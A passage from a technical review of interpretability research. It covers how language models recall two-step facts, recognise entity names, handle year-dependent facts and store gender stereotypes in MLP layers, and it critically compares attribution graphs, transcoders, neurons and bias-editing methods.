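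The swap shows that the answer depends on a representation of the state, but not that the model then looks up Texas's capital. The "Texas" features and the features for capitals both raise "Austin" directly. "Austin" could therefore be the top output because both groups promote it, with no neuron or feature responding to the combination. The graph also contains direct positive edges from "Dallas" to "Austin", so Lindsey and colleagues think the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

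### The same swap on other questions

Each graph explains one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are the successes. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tested how far the Dallas result extends. They gave Gemma-2-2B four kinds of two-step question and used a program to group the features. For each pair of prompts, they suppressed one prompt's features, amplified the other's and checked whether the other prompt's answer appeared. As a control, they repeated this with random features matched in number and layer.

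| Question asks for | Pairs | Grouped features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a given character | 90 | 77.8% | 0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The groups far outperform random features, so they pick out something the model uses. But the percentages overstate how often the model reaches the answer through the intermediate step. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of three groups (for the first question, the city, the state and the capital) and counted a success if any of them worked. If the default strength failed, they searched for a better one. Amplifying the features for "Sacramento" can make a model output "Sacramento" whether or not it represents California. Success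 rates for swapping only the state would test the two-step route.

### The second fact has to be available later

Suppose the neurons that map Texas to Austin sit in layer 8, but the model doesn't represent Texas until layer 12. The model stores both facts but can't combine them in one pass, because a transformer never returns to a lower layer. In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran, Gottesman and colleagues looked for this problem in six Llama and Pythia models with up to 70 billion parameters.

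They built 82,020 queries such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", which require the model to get from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. They removed queries the model could answer by a shortcut, where it still said "Yoko Ono" after they deleted either the song or the words "the performer of". From the remaining queries, they made one set that the model answered correctly and another that it got wrong even though it answered both halves correctly when asked separately.

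To find out when each person appears, they inserted the vector from a token into a separate prompt that lists names with short descriptions, then checked whether the model went on to describe Lennon or Ono. The first relation comes before the song's name in the sentence, so the vector at "Imagine" can already encode the performer. The table covers queries that the models answered correctly and gives the average layer at which each person first became readable.

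| Model (number of layers) | Lennon at "Imagine" | Ono at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 49% of cases, layer 7.7 | 71%, layer 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 46%, layer 8.9 | 74%, layer 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 63%, layer 27.1 | 86%, layer 30.7 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 73%, layer 5.0 | 77%, layer 13.5 |

The order fits a two-step route. For some models, though, the intermediate person could never be decoded in half of the cases, so either the method missed it or the model answered without it. Hanna and Ameisen also caution that a model doesn't necessarily use the information that can be decoded from it.

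In all six models, MLP layers at the last token ranked the predicted word first more often than attention layers did. Geva and colleagues found the reverse for one-step facts in GPT-2 XL, where attention usually supplied the answer. One explanation is that MLP layers look up the second fact at the end of the prompt, after attention has moved Lennon's identity there, instead of the model fetching that fact from the song's name. If so, an edit that changed Lennon's spouse only in early layers, at the last token of his name, might leave the two-step answer unchanged.

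In four of the six models, the intermediate person appeared in later layers on average when the model answered wrong, but the differences were mostly small. Back-patching gives stronger evidence. Biran and colleagues copied a vector from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same token and let the model continue, which gave the result of the first step another pass through the layers it had missed. For up to 66% of the wrong answers, some choice of layers produced the right one, but the search for that choice used the correct answer. A 32-layer model has nearly 500 combinations of an earlier and a later layer, so it would help to know how often the same search produces some other plausible name.

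### Names the model recognizes

A model has to recognize a person's name before it can retrieve a fact about them, but it can recognize a name without having stored the fact. When continuing text, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the sport played by Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, with "Pickleball". When asked the question as an assistant, it responds with an apology that it can't find a record of him.

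Lindsey and colleagues traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. These are active by default in conversations with a user, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. For Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

They tested this by steering (changing features' activations by hand). Amplifying the known-answer features on the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, and in one case chess. Inhibiting them on the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Underspecified". But amplifying the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question. Most of these interventions needed activations far above their usual levels, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism.

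The circuit may also explain one kind of hallucination. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous deep learning paper that he didn't write. Some of the known-entity features were weakly active, and inhibiting them strongly enough made the model refuse. The model may have answered because the name was familiar, and then guessed a paper from Karpathy's field. This is a single case, but Zucchet and colleagues similarly found that small models give confident wrong attributes for people who weren't in their training data.

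Lindsey and colleagues relate their results to *Do I Know This Entity?*, in which Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find features for known and unknown entities. Those features also causally affected whether a model treated a question about an entity as one it could answer.

### Dictionary features compared with raw neurons

All of this assumes that learned features describe the model better than its own neurons do. Ye and colleagues tested this assumption on eight measures from SAEBench, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, and found that features and neurons scored in a similar range. The table shows three results for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Probe accuracy measures how well a few features can identify a property such as sentiment. Absorption measures how much a simple concept is split across several features, so lower is better.

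| | Probe accuracy | Absorption | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.846 | 0.087 | 0.699 |
| Transcoder | 0.854 | 0.025 | 0.637 |
| All neurons | 0.827 | 0.000 | 1 |
| Ten most active neurons | 0.768 | 0.000 | 0.160 |
| Model with random weights | 0.798 | 0.007 | 1 |

The random model's accuracy shows that this probe distinguishes little. The last column favors dictionaries, because ten neurons reproduce only 16% of the layer's output. But the dictionaries may have had more than ten features active, so this isn't a matched comparison.

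Another of the benchmark's tests measures whether an edit can change one attribute of an entity, such as Japan's capital, without changing others, such as its continent. The sparse autoencoder scored 0.985 for leaving other attributes alone and 0.002 for changing the intended one. A method that does nothing would also get a near-perfect score on the first measure.

Ye and colleagues also found that most transcoder features have no similar neuron in the original layer. They suspect that transcoders may invent features that the model doesn't have. The superposition hypothesis predicts the same mismatch, since a feature spread over many neurons would resemble none of them. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders clearly beat neurons on the measures of interpretability and reconstruction they used, even after they set weakly active neurons to zero. Neither study runs the comparison most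 relevant to factual recall, which would be to repeat the swap of Texas for California with an equally small set of neurons and see whether the model still answers "Sacramento".

### Facts that depend on the year

The triples in most recall experiments have no date, so "president of the United States" has no single right object. In *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026) built attribution graphs for questions about sport, politics and culture from 2020 to 2024, and kept the features that recurred across many graphs. This partly overcomes the weakness of a single prompt's graph.

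In Gemma 2 2B, researchers found general features for years in layers 4 to 7, such as one for four-digit years, and features that respond to one particular year. Some of these year-specific features respond to content associated with a period, such as language about the coronavirus pandemic (layer 7) or stock market terms (layer 14). When the researchers tested such features on people, places and events from different years, the features fired mainly on items from their own period. Qwen3-4B had similar features, but LLaMA 3.2 1B showed the pattern only weakly.

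Govindan and colleagues then inverted the activations of all 31 general year features. They took the probability of the answer the model gives when asked about the most recent case and subtracted the probability of the answer it gives when the question names the year. For 2020, this difference rose from −0.052 to +0.036, while inverting 31 random features gave −0.050. So these features help the model use a stated year. They needn't store any facts about that year, because a model that no longer processes "2020" correctly would fail to retrieve those facts wherever they are stored.

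### Attention, errors and skipped steps

An attribution graph can show that features at "Jordan" raise the score of "basketball" through attention heads, but not why those heads attended to "Jordan". The attention weights would differ between selection by attention and the additive account, but the method holds them constant, so it can't decide between the two. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph links the letter of the correct option to the model's answer but omits the step in which the model identifies 1945 as correct.

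Error nodes may hide the recall step itself. In graphs for the 18-layer model, only about 61% of the influence from the prompt to the output ran entirely through features. Ameisen and colleagues say their dictionaries are too small to have a feature for everything the model knows. Famous subjects probably have their own features, while the path for an obscure scientist's birthplace may begin at an error node with no visible cause. The successful graphs about Dallas and Michael Jordan are therefore weak evidence of how the model recalls facts about obscure subjects.

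A transcoder can also match an MLP layer's output by a different route from the one the model takes. Ameisen and colleagues found that perturbations had similar effects in the replacement model and the real model one layer later, but the discrepancies grew over further layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives a specific reason to worry about two-step facts. In a toy model with a known circuit, a cross-layer transcoder could replace a chain of steps with several one-step links and still reproduce the behavior. The paper attributes this partly to commonly used sparsity penalties.

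The sparsity penalty in "Circuit Tracing" can favor features that skip an intermediate step. For a weakly active feature, the penalty is roughly proportional to its activation times the length of its concatenated value vectors. Suppose one feature writes "Texas" at layer 5 and another reads it and writes "Austin" at layer 15, each with an activation and a length of 1. Their combined penalty is 2. A single layer 5 feature that writes both vectors has a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. If both options reconstruct the layer outputs equally well, training favors the single feature, which writes "Austin" without first reading "Texas".

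In the Dallas graph, the direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin" could therefore come from the transcoder rather than from a shortcut in Claude. The path through Texas is harder to dismiss, because the penalty discourages it and the swap changed the real model's answer to "Sacramento".

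## Stereotyped associations in MLP layers

Besides facts, models learn associations that have no right answer. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a GPT-2 model that reads "The nurse said that" and gives "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. This broadly resembles predicting "Seattle" after "Space Needle", since in both cases a subject evokes an attribute that attention has to carry to the end of the prompt.

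Both "he" and "she" are acceptable continuations of a prompt about a nurse, so an experimenter can't keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly, as most recall studies do. The experimenter can only measure the difference between the two probabilities. Part of that difference is expected, because most nurses are women and a model trained to predict text should learn that "she" is the more common continuation. An edit to the Space Needle's location has a clear target, but an edit to the nurse association could aim for equal probabilities or for the proportions among real nurses.

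A model also needs to store little to associate occupations with pronouns. Choosing between two pronouns takes at most one bit per occupation, so 300 occupations need at most 300 bits.

### Swapping "nurse" for "man"

Vig and colleagues introduced the mediation analysis that Meng and colleagues later adapted into causal tracing. For a prompt *u*, they measure the lean as a ratio:

$$y(u) = \frac{p(\text{he}\mid u)}{p(\text{she}\mid u)}$$

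This is about 0.14 for "The nurse said that" and 13.1 for "The man said that". The total effect of replacing "nurse" with "man" is the relative change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To find a component's indirect effect, the experimenter leaves "nurse" in the prompt but sets the component to the value it takes with "man" in the prompt.

The researchers ran 2,873 prompts, made from 17 templates and 169 single-token professions, through GPT-2 models of five sizes. The average total effect was between 97 and 225, compared with 0.12 for a small GPT-2 with random weights, so the association comes from training. The logarithm of the total effect correlated moderately (0.35 to 0.45) with crowd workers' ratings of how gendered each profession is.

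The neurons with the strongest effects were in the word embeddings and the first layer. In GPT-2 small, 4% of all neurons were enough to reproduce the full effect, and 57% of those came from these two levels. Vig and colleagues use "neuron" to mean a single coordinate of the model's hidden states, so the result isn't specific to MLP layers. The embeddings also have a built-in advantage, because replacing all of their values at "nurse" is the same as typing "man" instead. Since "man" is male by definition, the swap replaces a stereotyped gender with an explicit one and also removes the job.

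They conclude that neurons amplify one another, because in GPT-2 small the separate indirect effects add up to 4.0, while changing all neurons together gives an effect of 112.3. But measuring effects as a ratio could produce much of this gap by itself. For example, if 100 neurons each multiply the ratio by 1.05, their separate gains add up to 5, but together they multiply it by about 131.

### Early MLP layers at the occupation

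*Locating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2024) traced 1,000 biased sentences about occupations in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. It measured bias as the absolute difference between the probabilities of "he" and "she" and restored ten MLP layers at a time. The bottom MLP layers had the largest effect at the last token of the occupation, while attention had its effect in the top layers at the end of the sentence. In GPT-2 XL, upper MLP layers around layer 35 also had some effect. Freezing the MLP outputs removed the effect of clean states in the bottom layers, as it does for facts.

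The noise in this experiment is harder to interpret than the noise in factual tracing because it is added to every token instead of only the subject. In "The nurse is crying because", noise on "because" can stop the model from expecting a pronoun at all, which shrinks the gap between "he" and "she" even if the link between nurses and women is intact. Taking the absolute value of the gap also hides whether a restored state brings back a preference for "she" or creates one for "he".

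Replacing one profession with another avoids the noise. Prakash and Lee (2024), in *Interpreting Bias in Large Language Models*, used templates like Vig and colleagues' and replaced each profession's MLP outputs with those for "wrestler" or "nanny", whichever had the opposite stereotype. Doing this in layers 1 to 5 at the profession's last token reversed the order of "he" and "she" in 75% of prompts for LLaMA-3-8B and 73% for Mistral-7B, but less often for LLaMA-2-7B.

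The swap may have changed more than gender, though. Prakash and Lee had each model continue 20 of the prompts where the order had reversed. The continuations clearly fitted the original profession in only 40% of cases for LLaMA-3-8B and 55% for Mistral. In many cases, the early layers had probably switched from representing a nurse to representing a wrestler, and the pronoun changed along with the profession.

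The later steps also resemble factual recall. Patching up to 100 selected attention heads never reversed the order, but patching whole attention outputs in about 15 layers of LLaMA-3-8B reversed it in 80% of prompts. MLP layers 21 and above had little influence at the last position, and patching them left the order unchanged in 93% of prompts.

A stereotyped association can start from an activity instead of a person. LLaMA-3-8B tends to complete "Washing the dishes is the duty of the" with words like "wife". When Prakash and Lee replaced the output of MLP layer 1 at "dishes" with its output for "road", the top predictions became words like "residents" and "municipality".

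In *BIASEDIT*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) traced gender and race stereotypes in GPT2-medium, which has 24 layers. They used 500 sentences from StereoSet, a benchmark of paired sentences such as "Girls tend to be more soft than boys" and the same sentence with "determined" in place of "soft". They added noise to the words that name a group and measured the absolute difference in log probability between the two sentences. The MLP layers with the largest effects were layers 0 to 5 for gender, with a peak at layer 5, and layers 0 to 10 for race. In the upper layers, the token just before the stereotyped word mattered more.

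### Candidate neurons in GPT-2 small

None of this identifies individual neurons. D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, looked for them in GPT-2 small by scoring each unit by how much more active it was on a stereotyped word than on the alternatives:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a_{\text{stereotype}}}{a_{\text{anti-stereotype}}} + \frac{a_{\text{stereotype}}}{a_{\text{unrelated}}}\right)$$

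The 200 highest-scoring units of each kind were spread over all 12 layers; an even spread would put about 17 in each. Among the feed-forward (MLP) units, layer 4 had the most, with 33, followed by layer 1 with 25. Among the attention units, layer 0 had the most, with 30, and layer 5 had 23.

The highest score, about 708,000, probably reflects the formula more than the unit. Dividing an activation of 0.7 by one of 0.000001 gives 700,000, so the ranking favors units that happened to be almost inactive on one of the comparison words.

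Setting the top 100 feed-forward units to zero, one at a time, lowered the likelihood of stereotyped completions by 0.03% on average and by 0.38% at most. Zeroing 41 of them raised the likelihood. These units are coordinates of the MLP layer's output, not its hidden neurons, so these results are weak evidence about MLP neurons.

D'Souza also trained a classifier on the outputs of attention heads to tell stereotyped sentences from their counterparts. It was right about 73% of the time for GPT-2 small and 80% for Llama 3.2 1B, and removing about 5% of the units reduced it to guessing. Zeroing the most influential units in the models hardly changed the models' preferences, so the classifier evidently relied on information that the models didn't need. The classifier was also given whole sentences, including the stereotyped word, so it may have learned which words the benchmark's writers tend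 to choose for stereotypes. A classifier given only GPT-2's token embeddings did about as well.

### Effects and costs of interventions

Cai and colleagues used their tracing result to choose where to edit. For 299 occupations, they searched for new MLP outputs that make the model split the combined probability of "he" and "she" evenly, then wrote them into layers 3 to 8 with a least-squares update like MEMIT's. Xu and colleagues instead trained small editor networks that turn the gradient from a batch of paired sentences into a weight change. They trained these networks to make the two sentences in each pair equally likely while keeping the probability of meaningless sentences unchanged.

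The table compares these methods with D'Souza's group ablation. Cai and colleagues measure bias as the gap, in percentage points, between "he" and "she" on Vig and colleagues' profession templates. The other two studies use StereoSet's stereotype score, the share of pairs in which the model prefers the stereotyped sentence. The ideal score is 50%.

| Intervention | Model | Bias before and after | Language ability before and after |
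|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, MLP layers 3 to 8 | GPT-J | 23.4 → 7.5 | 69.1% → 68.6% |
| Cai and colleagues, fine-tuning as a baseline | GPT-J | 23.4 → 10.2 | 69.1% → 42.9% |
| Xu and colleagues, last three MLP layers, gender | GPT2-medium | 65.6% → 49.4% | 93.4% → 84.6% |
| Xu and colleagues, last two MLP layers, gender | Llama3-8B | 72.3% → 49.2% | 95.8% → 82.4% |
| D'Souza, zeroing attention units | Llama 3.2 1B | 58.2% → 57.7% | 91.1% → 91.0% |

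Cai and colleagues measure language ability by accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage (the LAMBADA benchmark). The others measure it by how often the model prefers a meaningful sentence to a meaningless one, where guessing gives 50%. Xu and colleagues describe their edits as having "little to no impact" on language ability, but Llama3-8B lost more than a quarter of its margin over guessing. Its accuracy on one reading comprehension benchmark also fell from 70% to 65.2%, though other benchmarks changed less.

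Cai and colleagues' edit looks best because it reduces bias substantially with small side effects. They report an average reduction of 71.4% across five models and three datasets, but the figures in their results table average about 59%.

Suppressing units had almost no side effects, but it also barely changed the stereotyped associations. D'Souza didn't ablate groups of MLP units, so the comparison doesn't show that suppressing neurons is generally worse than editing weights.

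Prakash and Lee fine-tuned either MLP layers 1 to 4 or the 100 most important attention heads on sentences with the gendered words swapped. They then scored the models on profession templates, where 0.5 means no preference. In LLaMA-3-8B, fine-tuning the MLP layers only lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.99, even though patching those layers had reversed most pronouns. Fine-tuning the heads lowered it to 0.65. In Mistral-7B, the two methods worked about equally well (0.68 and 0.69). Prakash and Lee didn't report scores for general language ability.

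### How much depends on the benchmark

StereoSet measures stereotype preference in two formats, and the results differ between them. In D'Souza's results before any ablation, GPT-2 small preferred the stereotype in 61.7% of cases when it chose a word within a sentence, but in only 50.2% when it chose a follow-up sentence. For Llama 3.2 1B, the figures were 64.3% and 51.7%. In the follow-up-sentence format, then, both models showed almost no bias to locate.

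Changing the words can have an even larger effect. Xu and colleagues replaced StereoSet's stereotyped and anti-stereotyped terms with synonyms from a dictionary database, and Llama3-8B's gender score fell from 72.3% to 45.4% before any editing. Either the association is tied to particular words, or many of the automatic synonyms don't fit their sentences. On this reworded version, editing moved Mistral-7B's score away from the ideal, from 48.2% to 58.2%.

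The stereotype score also ignores the size of each preference. A model that strongly favors the stereotype in half of the pairs and strongly opposes it in the other half scores a perfect 50%. Xu and colleagues seem to have computed each edit from the same test sentences they used to score it, so the score is more like ROME's efficacy score than its paraphrase score.

Where the effect appears can also depend on the measure. Vig and colleagues repeated their analysis with "person" in place of "man" and "they" as the pronoun. In GPT-2 medium, the effect was smaller and spread much more evenly across the layers. For sentences like "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", they studied attention heads instead of neurons. In GPT-2 small, ten of the 144 heads together had as much effect as all 144, and the first six their search picked were in layers 4 and 5.

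### Where the association is stored

The best layers to edit differ between studies. Cai and colleagues say the success of their edit proves their tracing result. On the profession templates, editing GPT-J's layers 3 to 8 reduced the gap to 7.5 points, compared with 12.8 for layers 13 to 18 and 23.1, almost the original value, for layers 21 to 26. But Xu and colleagues got their best results by editing the last layers of GPT2-medium, although their tracing had pointed to the first layers.

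The two methods affect different parts of the computation. Cai and colleagues' update responds to activations at the occupation, and by layer 21 attention has probably already read the attribute from there. Xu and colleagues compute gradients from whole sentences, so their edits can also act where the model predicts the next word and override what the lower layers supplied. Neither result shows which weights learned the association in training.

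Recall studies also try to exclude answers that a model guesses from a cue, such as a Swedish-sounding name. A stereotype experiment studies the effect of the cue itself, so it has no separate case of genuine recall for comparison. The problem is worse because the association is only one bit of information, which the embedding of "nurse" alone has more than enough room to store.

Cai and colleagues also tested ten gender-neutral occupations that they hadn't edited, and the gap fell by about a third there as well. They count this as a benefit, and it may be one, but when editing facts, changing ten neighboring subjects would count as damage. The drop also suggests that occupations share a gender feature, or that the edit made the models less sensitive to gender in general. The word list they took from Vig and colleagues includes "actress" and "monk", and they describe removing only the neutral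 words from it. The edit may therefore have taught the models that "he" is as likely as "she" after "The actress said that", which would replace a correct association rather than a stereotype.

Editing one occupation at a time would help show whether the model stores these associations separately or in a shared feature. If "nurse" has its own entry in the MLP layers, editing that entry should not change the pronouns the model predicts for "librarian" and "actress", whereas editing a feature shared by the three words should shift the pronouns for all of them together.
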